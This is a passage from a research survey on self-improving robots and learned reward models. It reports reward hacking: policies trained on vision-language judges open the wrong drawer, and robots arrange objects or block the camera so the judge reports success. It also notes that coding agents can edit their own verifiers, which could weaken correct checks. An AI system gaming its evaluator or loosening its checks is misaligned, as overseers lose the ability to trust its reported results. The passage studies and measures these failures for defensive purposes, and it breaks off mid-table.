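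People still reset the scenes for DGAC and marked each attempt as a success or failure. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates most of both jobs with a system called FIND. Its eight tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug and taking it off again. The robot never has to restore a fixed starting scene, because the end of one task is a possible start for another. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are feasible in the current scene. The system chooses among them with probability roughly proportional to each task's recent failure rate, so the robot mostly practises what it does badly. The same model compares images from before and after each attempt to decide whether it succeeded.

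FIND leaves the original vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small second policy to adjust its movements. Over five runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9% in separate test attempts scored by people. The automatic judge's running success rate ended at 70.4%, so there was no sign that it had become much more lenient than the human scorers.

Fang and colleagues also report that in a representative six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 of those cases, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. One person could probably look after several such robots, but could not leave them running unattended overnight.

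### Improving programs instead of policies

Coding agents can also improve a robot without training a policy, by rewriting the programs that control it. ASPIRE, published in July 2026, works this way. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) says that ASPIRE's agents diagnose failures from detailed recordings and add validated fixes to a growing library of skills. ASPIRE's developers report large gains on three benchmarks.

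In *PyRUA-REAL*, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a real two-armed robot. One agent chooses the experiments and the general approach, while another writes the code, runs the robot and diagnoses failures. The agents store facts about the workplace, records of what they have tried, and reusable code. The finished programs run without a language model. The robot's reported success rate averages 91.1% across eight tasks, which include towel folding, tic-tac-toe and block stacking.

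That figure pools attempts across successive versions of each program, so it is not the success rate of any finished version. Push-T took about 45 hours to reach its first complete success but has a recorded success rate of more than 91%, so the recorded attempts probably omit much of the early trial and error. The average also includes some attempts in which a language model helped during the task. The program for plugging in an Ethernet cable failed all four of its unaided attempts, and succeeded in 10 of 17 when a language model made decisions between stages. If only unaided attempts counted, that task would score zero and the average could not exceed 87.5%, even if the other seven tasks were perfect.

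The paper also reports an average of about 84% on a simulated benchmark with five equally weighted categories. The reported scores in three of them are 74%, 56% and 41%, so even perfect scores in the other two would give an average of about 74%.

The records of individual tasks are more informative. In block stacking, the median time for a full cycle fell from 285 to 156 seconds after the first success, and the full-cycle success rate rose from 88.7% to 98.7%. On another task, no one was available to help with discs that the robot could not grasp, so the agent developed a way to push them within the gripper's reach and later reused it for tic-tac-toe. People did step in elsewhere, to suggest a vision model that the agent had overlooked in a simulated task and to resolve an episode in which an agent kept working around a false contact signal.

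Unlike ENPIRE's agents, these agents could repair their own verifier. In tic-tac-toe, the verifier rejected a correctly placed ring because it had merged two touching rings into one shape. The agent looked at the image, corrected the detection code without changing the acceptance threshold, and then ran 50 regression checks. This repair was good, but the same freedom would let an agent weaken a correct check. The median wait between physical trials was 16.9 minutes when an extra agent reviewed programs before each trial and 3.4 minutes without the reviewer, although the two periods came one after the other and may have differed in other ways.

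Getting better at a task may not make an agent better at noticing failure. In *RoboARCade* (2026), a coding agent initially solved 19 of 50 simulated trials, and three forms of autonomous improvement raised this to between 26 and 32. The agent wrongly declared the task done in 12 trials before improvement and in 12 to 15 afterwards. Nearly all the gain came from trials that had previously run out of time.

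The following table shows how much human work remained in each system.

| System | What changes | What people still did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENPIRE | Training code and policies | Set tasks, recorded examples, assessed verifiers and resets | 99% on three tasks, with eight retries |
| RECAP | Policy | Gave demonstrations and live corrections | 41.3% to 61.3% on five tasks, when rerun without corrections |
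| ASPIRE | Control programs and skills | Supplied the benchmark tasks | Large gains on three benchmarks |
| DGAC | Policy, world model and value model | Gave 25 demonstrations per task, reset scenes, labelled outcomes | 40% to 81% on seven tasks |
| FIND | Small corrective policy | Listed the tasks, gave 50 demonstrations for each, rescued scenes | 55% to 71.9% on eight tasks |
| PyRUA-REAL | Control programs and skills | Set goals and the conditions to cover, gave some hints | 91.1% on eight tasks, pooled over versions |

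The results in the last column are not directly comparable, because the systems attempted different tasks and counted success differently. Companies have also announced their own systems. General Robotics, for example, introduced "AutoEngineering" for robots in a 2026 post, which Han and colleagues list as a project report.

### Getting better at getting better

A higher success rate shows that the learner has improved, but not that the improver has. Many of these papers use the phrase *recursive self-improvement*, which requires the system to revise its improver and then learn with the revised version. Han and colleagues propose four levels of evidence to distinguish these claims.

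| Level | What the evidence shows | Example from the pin task |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts during an attempt, and the change disappears at the reset | It shifts its aim after a miss |
| L1 | The robot keeps a gain that helps in later, independent attempts | Its new policy inserts more pins the next day |
| L2 | The system revises part of its improver and uses the revision in later learning | It rewrites its training code and trains the next policy with it |
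| L3 | The revised improver produces larger gains than the old one under controlled conditions | From the same policy and with the same robot time, the new code produces a better policy than the old code |

The levels grade the evidence for a particular claim, so one system can have results at several levels. They do not measure autonomy, so a robot with no human help may have evidence only for L1, and one that relies on human demonstrations could in principle reach L3.

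For the top level, Han and colleagues define the gain from an improver φ as

$$G(\varphi; x_0, B, \mathcal{T}) = J_{\mathcal{T}}\big(U_{\varphi}^{B}(x_0)\big) - J_{\mathcal{T}}(x_0)$$

Here x₀ is the starting learner and B is the budget, which covers robot time, computing, human labour and resets. U is the complete improvement run within that budget. J is the learner's score on a set of tasks 𝒯 that played no part in the training, as measured by an independent test. The value of a revised improver φ′ is then

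$$\Delta G = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\varphi'; x_0, B, \mathcal{T}) - G(\varphi; x_0, B, \mathcal{T})\big]$$

where the average covers repeated runs, starting learners and groups of tasks. Suppose a policy starts at 40%. If the old training code takes it to 60% and the revised code takes it to 70%, the gains are 20 and 30 points, and ΔG is 10 points. But ΔG would also be 10 points if the old code dragged the policy down to 20% and the new code dragged it down to 30%. Han and colleagues therefore require the revised improver to produce a positive gain of its own as well as a relative advantage.

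They recommend two versions of the comparison. In one, both improvers receive identical data, which tests how well they use it. In the other, each collects its own data within the same budget. The second version is necessary because a revised improver may do better by exploring better, which a test on identical data would hide. L3 also requires records showing that the system itself generated the revision. If an engineer writes better training code, learning improves, but the improvement isn't recursive.

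Han and colleagues' criteria suggest a level for each system, although their paper does not classify the systems by name. The evidence for RECAP and FIND supports L1, because each retains a better policy while its learning procedure stays the same. ASPIRE's stored skills also fit L1. DGAC is borderline because it retrains the world model and value model that generate its corrections, and both are part of the improver. But Han and colleagues hold that a policy and a model training each other is not enough to show that the procedure has been revised, so L1 seems the safer choice.

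ENPIRE arguably reaches L2, since its agents rewrite the training code and then use the new version. However, its main metric mixes L1 with L0, because allowing retries gives credit for adjustments that the robot makes within a single attempt. PyRUA-REAL also seems to reach L2, because its stored record of failures guides later experiments.

In two studies, agents reused what had been learned on earlier tasks, but neither study establishes L3. ENPIRE's agents wrote a summary of what they had learned from pin insertion, and agents that received it reached a high success rate on the graphics-card task. To count as L3, this result would need a comparison with agents that had the same budget but no summary. Wang and colleagues gave agents eight new tasks with and without a library of skills from earlier ones. Average success was 40.0% with the library and 21.3% without. This is good evidence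 that the skills transfer, but stored skills count as part of the learner, so the two groups did not start out the same.

The survey's tables include a closer match, RoboCoach, which uses a world model to guide which skills a robot practises next. On three real tasks, success rose from 13.3% to 75.0% with 150 extra human demonstrations, while a control that collected experience uniformly reached 30.0%. This suggests that a better way of choosing practice can matter a great deal. For RoboCoach to qualify as L3, its developers would also have to show that the system had produced that better way itself, and that both methods used the same total resources. The comparisons that Han and colleagues recommend as examples to follow come from software agents such as Dream-RSI and Escher-Loop, which test programs that write later programs, so they do not show that any physical robot has reached L3.

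### When practice does not add up

Even L1 is not guaranteed. Han and colleagues cite *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that more self-collected experience does not necessarily beat more human demonstrations. This weakens the economic case for autonomous practice, which still takes robot time and some supervision. Fang and colleagues compare FIND only with its starting policy and simplified versions of itself, so their results do not show what a few more hours of demonstrations would have achieved.

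The other negative result comes from Wang's own experiment, a single long run in a simulated kitchen. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge and move aside anything already there, which takes about 15 steps. Coding agents wrote the robot's programs, improved its skills and installed new vision models. Every change had to pass physical tests in the simulator. People could repair the testing system but could not write any robot code. After 123 rounds over several weeks, the robot had never completed the main task. It sometimes succeeded at an easier one, putting an object in a sink, but mostly because it happened to drop the object there.

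The agents did make some progress. They were not told that the condiments started out of view. Once the evaluator reported that the target was not visible, an agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in the one it received, and built a working search skill by round 16. Wang concludes that the agents rarely held the system back, and describes three other obstacles.

The first was the phrase "the top shelf". The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which was on top, so the agent wrote code to work it out with geometry. The code grew to about 3,000 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, and still failed when the viewpoint changed. When Wang tried a fairly small vision-language model on four recorded images, it found the right shelf in all of them. The agent that wrote the geometric rules was itself a vision-language model and had received images of the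 failures, but it could affect the robot only through code. A person eventually suggested using a vision-language model on the robot, and the agents installed some, but no skill ever called them.

The second obstacle comes from the length of the task. If a task has *m* steps and pᵢ is the chance of completing step *i* after all the earlier ones have succeeded, then improving step *j* by Δpⱼ raises overall success by

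$$\Delta S = \Big(\prod_{i<j} p_i\Big)\,\Delta p_j\,\Big(\prod_{i>j} p_i\Big)$$

The first product is the chance of reaching step *j*, and the second is the chance of finishing afterwards. With 15 steps at 80% each, the robot completes the task 3.5% of the time. Making step 10 perfect raises this to only 4.4%. The robot also reaches step 10 in just 13% of attempts, so it gathers little experience there, and improvements to that step hardly show up in tests. Nearly all the accepted changes in Wang's experiment concerned perception, which comes first in every task. After one improvement to grasping passed repeated tests in new scenes, the robot went five rounds without completing a task.

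This probably explains much of the difference between Wang's result and ENPIRE's. ENPIRE's reset routine places the robot at the start of the hardest step, so every attempt gives it practice on that step. Wang similarly recommends test scenes that begin at the step being fixed. ENPIRE's tasks are also much shorter than clearing and stocking a fridge shelf.

The third obstacle was the evaluator, which for much of the run counted any location within a sphere around the base of the arm as reachable. The robot learned to park with the object at the edge of that sphere, to within a millimetre in hundreds of cases, and then could not reach it. Its behaviour drifted even though the evaluation signal stayed fixed. The system's memory also wrongly recorded some requests for new models as failed attempts, although nobody had tried them, and the agent then stopped making such requests.

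People made 113 repairs to the testing system, about two for every change the agents made that passed its tests. The experiment was one uncontrolled run on a single main task, so it cannot show that such systems must fail, and Wang does not claim that it does. But it does suggest that automating the robot's programming can leave people with a lot of work on the tests. The agents helped with this work several times by declining to change a skill and giving a reason that led Wang to a fault in the evaluator.

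## How does a learned reward mislead the robot that trains on it?

The faulty evaluator in Wang's kitchen experiment was a hand-written rule, so a person could find the error in the code and correct it. Many robots now get their reward from a vision-language reward model instead, a large neural network that can score many tasks without new code. Its errors are harder to find because they aren't in any line of code. A reward model that keeps retraining can drift in further ways, but a policy can learn to exploit even one that never changes.

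### From a video to a score

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. The model takes a video of the whole attempt and an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", and returns a whole number from 1 to 5. A 1 means the final scene shows no change relevant to the task, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the robot met every requirement.

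Other models score an attempt while it is under way. This helps with long tasks because the robot can earn some reward before it has ever succeeded, but progress is harder to judge than success. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* points out that a robot picking up the first of several objects looks much the same as when it picks up the second, so the model needs a record of earlier steps. Models that receive only a few frames can also miss a slipping grip or a slight misalignment.

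A reward model has to learn from failures as well as successes, but most robot datasets contain few failures. Lee and colleagues created more by cutting successful videos short and by having language models write new instructions that an existing video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure when the new instruction is to clean the pot. On a benchmark of 2,831 human-checked examples, the scores from the larger of their two reward models were off by an average of 0.67 points, the smallest error of the 22 models they compared.

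RoboReward was accurate enough to train a real robot arm. Training on its rewards raised the arm's success rate from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person scored the attempts instead, the same starting policy reached 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies in simulation against reward models of differing accuracy. Policies performed better when the reward model was more accurate on recorded attempts (r = 0.83), and they conclude that testing a reward model on recordings is a good way to predict how training will turn out. Their evidence supports this for the success rate, which is what they compared, but doesn't show what a policy learns to do when it fails. An average error gives equal weight to every recorded attempt of the same kind, however dangerous the mistake. Training makes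 high-scoring kinds of attempt more common, so a scoring error that affects few of the recordings can affect many of the attempts after training.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues) measured this effect in October 2026. In the main task, a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It is a *wrong-object failure* if the task fails and the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The remaining attempts are other failures, and in most of them the robot achieves very little. These labels come from the simulator's own record of the drawers' positions, which the reward model never receives.

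The robot started with a diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. Over 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

The group then trained copies of this policy for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. Some copies got their reward from *Robometer* (2026), a reward model by Anthony Liang and colleagues that learned to predict progress and success and to compare attempts. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was its estimate of the probability of success at the last frame. As a control, other copies received a ground-truth reward, the distance the middle drawer had actually opened. Further copies trained on RoboReward, or on the more elaborate recipe that Robometer's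 developers recommend, which penalizes each time step and stops counting once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6.

| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

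Under Robometer, the robot's success rate rose from about 17% to 27%, but the robot also went from opening the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven to one out of four. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that the reward was working. All five Robometer runs showed the same pattern. The control used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the difference must come from the reward.

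Luo and colleagues then built a matching full-size cabinet and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3, a common research arm, without training them further. Each row below covers 120 trials.

| Policy on the real robot | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

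Wrong-object failures differ by 14.2 points between the last two rows, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. The improvement in success under Robometer is too small for 120 trials to confirm. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that a bad habit can survive the move to a real machine, but not how quickly a robot would pick it up by practising on real drawers.

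### What the average leaves out

Before training, Robometer had passed the usual test for a reward model, which measures how often a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. This measure, called the AUROC, is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect ranking. Robometer's was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts.

That figure is an average over two very different comparisons. Against other failures, successes got the higher score 91.4% of the time. Against wrong-object failures they did so only 53.9% of the time, which is barely better than chance. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not, so

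$$0.850 \approx \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914$$

The easy comparisons make up 83% of the total, so the overall result hides how Robometer does on the hard ones. A weaker starting policy would make Robometer look even better, because it would fumble more often and produce more failures that are easy to recognize.

The group found the source of the confusion by rescoring stored videos under different instructions. When they replaced "open the middle drawer" with "pick up the cup", the scores for opened drawers fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. But when they asked for the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle one still scored higher (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward made the same mistake, so both models' scores depend on whether a drawer was opened but depend little on which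 one.

### Why success and error grow together

A reward model that ranks successes slightly above wrong-object failures might seem safe, because the policy should prefer the higher score. To see why it isn't, consider a training method that maximises the average reward but charges the policy for moving away from where it started. Let p⁰ be the starting probability of outcome c, p its probability after training and r its score. Training then maximises

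$$\sum_c p_c\, r_c \;-\; \beta \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{p_c^0}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum no transfer of probability from one outcome to another can bring a gain. This requires r − β ln(p/p⁰) to be the same for every outcome, which gives

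$$p_c = \frac{p_c^0\, e^{r_c/\beta}}{\sum_k p_k^0\, e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

Each outcome's new probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A small β means a weak penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities, and therefore strong optimisation.

Suppose the robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong-object failures and 69% other failures, and the learned reward scores these outcomes 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20 respectively. The starting percentages are close to those in the drawer task, but the scores are invented.

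| Strength of optimisation | Success | Wrong object | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Weak (β = 0.5) | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| Medium (β = 0.1) | 64% | 32% | 5% |
| Strong (β = 0.02) | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Wrong-object failures more than double before they decline. The reason is visible in how an outcome's probability changes as optimisation gets stronger, that is, as 1/β increases:

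$$\frac{d \ln p_c}{d(1/\beta)} = r_c - \bar r$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average score. An outcome becomes more common whenever it scores above that average, whether or not something else scores higher. At the start, the many fumbled attempts hold the average down to 0.32, so opening the wrong drawer for 0.55 is a large improvement. As fumbles disappear the average rises. It reaches 0.55 at a β of about 0.12, where wrong-object failures peak at 32%, and from then on only successes score above the average.

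The decline occurs only if training continues well past the peak, and in practice training may stop long before then. Luo and colleagues measured a second set of drawer runs every ten rounds, and the average rate of wrong-object failures rose from each measurement to the next. Optimising more gently only slowed the rise.

Successes must also score higher than wrong-object failures at the top of the range, because strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring outcomes. If the wrong drawer scored 0.65 in the example instead of 0.55, success would rise to 41% at β = 0.1 but fall to 9% at β = 0.02, where the robot would open the wrong drawer 91% of the time. If the two outcomes scored the same, the ratio of successes to wrong-drawer openings would never change, and the robot would end up opening the wrong drawer in 45% of attempts.

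Something close to the worse case happened in a separate experiment. The policy stayed fixed, and training could only choose which of 24 preset noise patterns to feed into it. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Training the same selector on how far the drawer actually opened produced 54 successes.

The formula is only approximate when training can change the whole policy, because the policy then also learns movements it never made before. Luo and colleagues applied it to the actual scores of the starting policy's attempts, setting β to match the increase in reward that training achieved. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Averaged over eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2, so the formula underestimated the harm.

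### Checking a reward before training on it

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so engineers can test a proposed reward before any training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward. They should expect trouble if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. The test takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

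Deciding which attempts the wrong ones could replace requires some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, the robot could turn any kind of attempt into a wrong-drawer attempt, so the score for wrong-drawer attempts should be compared with the overall average. In the group's second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. Its starting policy chose between the cubes mostly by position, so a wrong stack took the place of a correct one, and their scores had to be compared.

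When the decoy cube was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The group predicted that training would increase wrong stacks when the decoy was in that position and eliminate them when the cubes swapped places. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the second. They also fell to zero, as predicted, in a third arrangement that mixed near-red and blue decoys. The same reward model can thus produce a good or a bad policy depending on where two cubes stand, and an accuracy figure averaged over many scenes would not show this.

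In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks scored about 0.52 and the overall average was 0.34, so comparing them with the average would have raised a false alarm.

The check gave the right answer in all nine of the group's studies, and in seven of them the prediction came before training. That is a strong record, though it covers only two tasks. The check can test only for kinds of failure that somebody has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces occasionally. On real hardware, a person has to watch the videos and label them.

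### Putting the other objects back

Once the check has raised an alarm, the reward has to change. The obvious fix is to give no reward whenever the robot moves an object that the instruction doesn't name, but on the drawer task, training with this rule reduced the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre, so nearly every success lost its reward.

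Luo and colleagues found a better repair. After each simulated attempt, they copy the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and render the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the edited video shows the upper drawer where it began and the middle drawer still shut, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

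Training on the edited frames raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the true opening. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On the Franka arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, versus 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. To check that re-rendering alone did not explain the improvement, the group also re-rendered the scenes without moving anything back, and the wrong-object failures returned.

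The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back and a list of the objects the instruction names. A robot practising in a real kitchen has neither. The edited video also hides any damage to the rest of the scene. If a robot opened the right drawer but swept a glass off the counter, the reset would put the glass back, and the robot would earn the same score as one that left the glass alone. The method also cannot help when the robot handles the right object badly, such as by leaving a pin half inserted.

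### Imagined successes and weak signals

General-purpose vision-language models have made much cruder mistakes than confusing two drawers. Lee and colleagues give examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. In one video, the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5 and described fingers closing on the handle and dragging the box. It also gave a 5 when a toy monkey was still hanging in the air above its towel, and only a 2 when a drawer had been opened properly. When the robot trained with this model as the judge, its success rate at moving the monkey rose only from 5% to 10%.

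In *SOLE-R1* (March 2026), Schroeder, Weng and colleagues compared such judges under harsher conditions. Their robots began with random movements, had no demonstrations, and received no reward except the judge's. The paper's own judge, also called SOLE-R1, compares recent frames with the first one, writes a short explanation of what changed, and gives a progress score between −100 and 100. Robots that trained on it reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, nearly all of them simulated. Robots reached that level on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on 5 with Gemini.

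The paper sorts failures by comparing the progress reported by the judge with the robot's actual success. High reported progress with low success indicates reward hacking, which accounted for most failures under the general-purpose models. For example, robots learned to arrange objects or block the camera's view so that the judge reported success. When both figures are low, the judge has correctly scored the attempt as a failure, but its scores give the robot too little guidance to improve. Most of SOLE-R1's failures were of this kind. A robot might hover near an object or tap a handle repeatedly, while the scores varied too little to favour one movement over another.

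A manual review of 100 attempts supports this. The reviewers classed 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's as imagined successes, compared with 9% of SOLE-R1's. SOLE-R1 more often missed a brief event, such as a latch releasing (34%), or failed to identify the state of a partly hidden object (29%). The 100 attempts cover all the models, so only the large differences are meaningful. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so current models may do better.

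Schroeder and colleagues retrained their judge with different parts left out to find out what made it harder to exploit. Without videos of realistic failures, hacking increased because the judge scored scenes too highly when they only looked close to the goal. Without written explanations, the scores became flatter and noisier, and more robots failed for lack of guidance. The two kinds of failure therefore have partly different causes, so fixing one may not fix the other.

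A weak reward signal wastes robot time, but it is usually safer than a misleading one, because a robot that has learned nothing is easier to notice than one that has learned the wrong thing and reports success. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can exploit SOLE-R1's remaining errors in unfamiliar situations, and that physical robots need separate safety limits.

### Trading one error for another

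Researchers can also make a judge stricter without retraining it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) began with an ordinary vision-language model as the judge, which output only whether the robot had succeeded. On a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, the reward rose throughout training, although the robot never completed the task. The model often labelled an attempt a success as soon as the robot had picked up the nut.

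Their method, Demo2Reward, has a second model rewrite the instruction. It tests each version on clips from a few successful demonstrations, which people have marked to show when success occurs, and keeps any version that improves

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} \;+\; 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

The weights penalize a false success a hundred times as heavily as a missed one. A judge that always answered "no" would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the search may settle on one that rejects everything. The group therefore repeats the search several times and keeps the best result.

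In a can-moving task, rewriting the instruction reduced the judge's acceptance of unfinished clips from 26.1% to zero, but also reduced its recognition of real successes from 100% to 68.8%. Robots still learned considerably better with the stricter judge. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-made test for success.

The zero should be treated with some caution because it comes from the same three demonstrations that the method used to choose the instruction. More importantly, every rejected clip was the beginning of a successful attempt. None showed a robot completing the right movement on the wrong object, so a judge could score perfectly on these clips and still confuse two drawers. Some of the rewritten instructions were also fitted to the model's visual errors. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the gripper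 changed how the stick looked to the model. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction tuned this closely could stop working if the visual conditions changed.

### Do better judges solve the problem?

A better judge can fix a failure that people have already identified. Luo and colleagues trained a small verifier on 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator. In the second set of drawer runs, training on this verifier alone raised success by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score worked equally well, so Robometer added nothing once the labels were available. ENPIRE's agent-written verifiers similarly check the conditions that matter for one task. However, somebody has to produce a new verifier, and usually new labels, for each task, which is the work that a general reward model was meant to avoid.

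General judges have improved too, but the wrong-object error seems easy to overlook. Robometer's developers showed that RoboReward gave high scores to robots that handled the wrong object, which reinforced the wrong behaviour during training. Robometer later turned out to have the same weakness. RoboReward's training labels had already given handling the wrong object as an example of a low score of 1. RoboReward still gave wrong-drawer attempts an average of 0.95 on a different scale, from 0 to 1, the same as successes. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene. That would probably help with drawers and cubes, but it would help less with a grip that cracks a cup on the side facing away from the camera.

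The formula gives a reason to expect this pattern to continue. When the judge is poor and the policy is clumsy, almost any sign of progress scores above average, so many kinds of error become more common. A better judge gives obvious errors low scores, and training removes them. As the average score rises, the only errors that can keep becoming more common are those the judge scores about as highly as a real success. There should be fewer of these, but they will be the ones that look most like success on camera. A person who checks the same video may miss them too, so an independent audit has to measure something the video does not show, such as the position of each drawer.

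## What else drifts when a robot learns from its own experience?

The reward models in the drawer experiments never changed, so all the drift came from the policy. A robot that learns for months would probably also retrain its reward model, pick its own training data and keep a growing store of skills. All of these depend on what the robot did before, so an early error can affect what it learns from next. Its cameras also shift and its gripper wears over those months.

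### A judge that learns from the policy

A good reason to retrain a judge is that an improving policy produces kinds of attempt the judge has never scored. Han and colleagues describe eVTA0, a method that learns to estimate the probability of success from a policy's attempts and updates the estimate as practice produces more of them. Because the judge learns from the policy's attempts and also determines what the policy repeats, it influences its own training data.

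The danger is greatest when the judge is retrained on its own earlier verdicts. Half-inserted pins that it wrongly accepted are then labeled as successes, and the retrained judge accepts such pins with more confidence. After some rounds the policy does almost nothing that the judge rejects, so the two can agree more often even as fewer pins go all the way in.

Adding a second model may not help. Han and colleagues argue that a world model and a reward model that rely on the same visual cues can both accept the same physical error. They didn't test this with an experiment, and the more detailed evidence comes from software.

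Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let judges and the agents they score improve together. The agents are language-model programs that write code, proofs or scientific papers, and the judges are programs that review the results. Their system divides its search into periods called epochs:

1. One judge stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores every agent.
2. The system meanwhile creates challenger judges and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples whose correct labels come from people or from objective tests.
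3. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the judge only if it does better on the anchor. A tie keeps the old judge.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge, and rescores old agents when it needs them.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. For a judge with S correct and F incorrect verdicts, it is

$$\text{the 5th percentile of } \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\;1+F)$$

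The Beta distribution describes which true accuracies are plausible given that record. A judge with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 0.64, and one with 85 out of 100 gets about 0.78, so a judge can't win on a lucky start alone. The erasure in step 4 also matters, because when Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a new judge was introduced (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher). The search would have continued to depend on the old judge's verdicts.

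On a software-engineering benchmark, this method produced an agent that passed 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without an evolving judge. The paper-reviewing experiment is more relevant to drift. A reviewer from the older kind of search accepted AI-written papers between 1.4 and 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Each time a reviewer was replaced, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but lost some accuracy on the labelled papers.

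In the paper's one robot experiment, language models wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The walking course, rather than the judge, changed between epochs.

An anchor limits the judge's loss of accuracy only on the kinds of attempt it contains. If every measured accuracy is within η of the true value, a replacement can lower the judge's true accuracy on the anchor by at most 2η, but a policy in training keeps producing kinds of attempt that the anchor lacks. A robot's anchor would therefore need fresh examples from time to time, with labels from something like a depth gauge, and people would have to do some of that work. Other developers avoid the problem by not retraining the judge. Han and colleagues mention a system, Self-EFM, that computes its own progress reward but freezes the reward model before the robot starts practising. The judge's errors then stay constant,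 as Robometer's did.

### Keeping only the attempts that look successful

A robot can also spoil its training data while its judge stays the same. In one simple recipe, the robot practises, keeps the attempts that its judge accepts, and trains its policy to imitate them. To see how errors build up, take the pin task again and assume the following:

- The robot starts from demonstrations in which every pin goes fully in.
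- The policy imitates each kind of attempt as often as that kind appears in its training set.
- One in ten imitations of a full insertion stops halfway, because the last few millimetres are the hardest. An imitation of a half insertion always stops halfway.
- The judge accepts every full insertion and a share *f* of the half insertions. It rejects all other failures, which are equally common whichever kind the policy imitates.
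- The accepted attempts replace the previous training set.

Let *x* be the number of half insertions in the training set for each full one, and let *m* = 0.1 be the share of full insertions that go wrong in imitation. Practice then produces *x* + *m* half insertions for every 1 − *m* full ones. The judge keeps a share *f* of the half insertions, so the next training set has

$$x' = \frac{f\,(x+m)}{1-m}$$

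The table gives the resulting share of half insertions in the training set. In the last row, the original demonstrations always make up a fifth of that set.

| Arrangement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Eventually |
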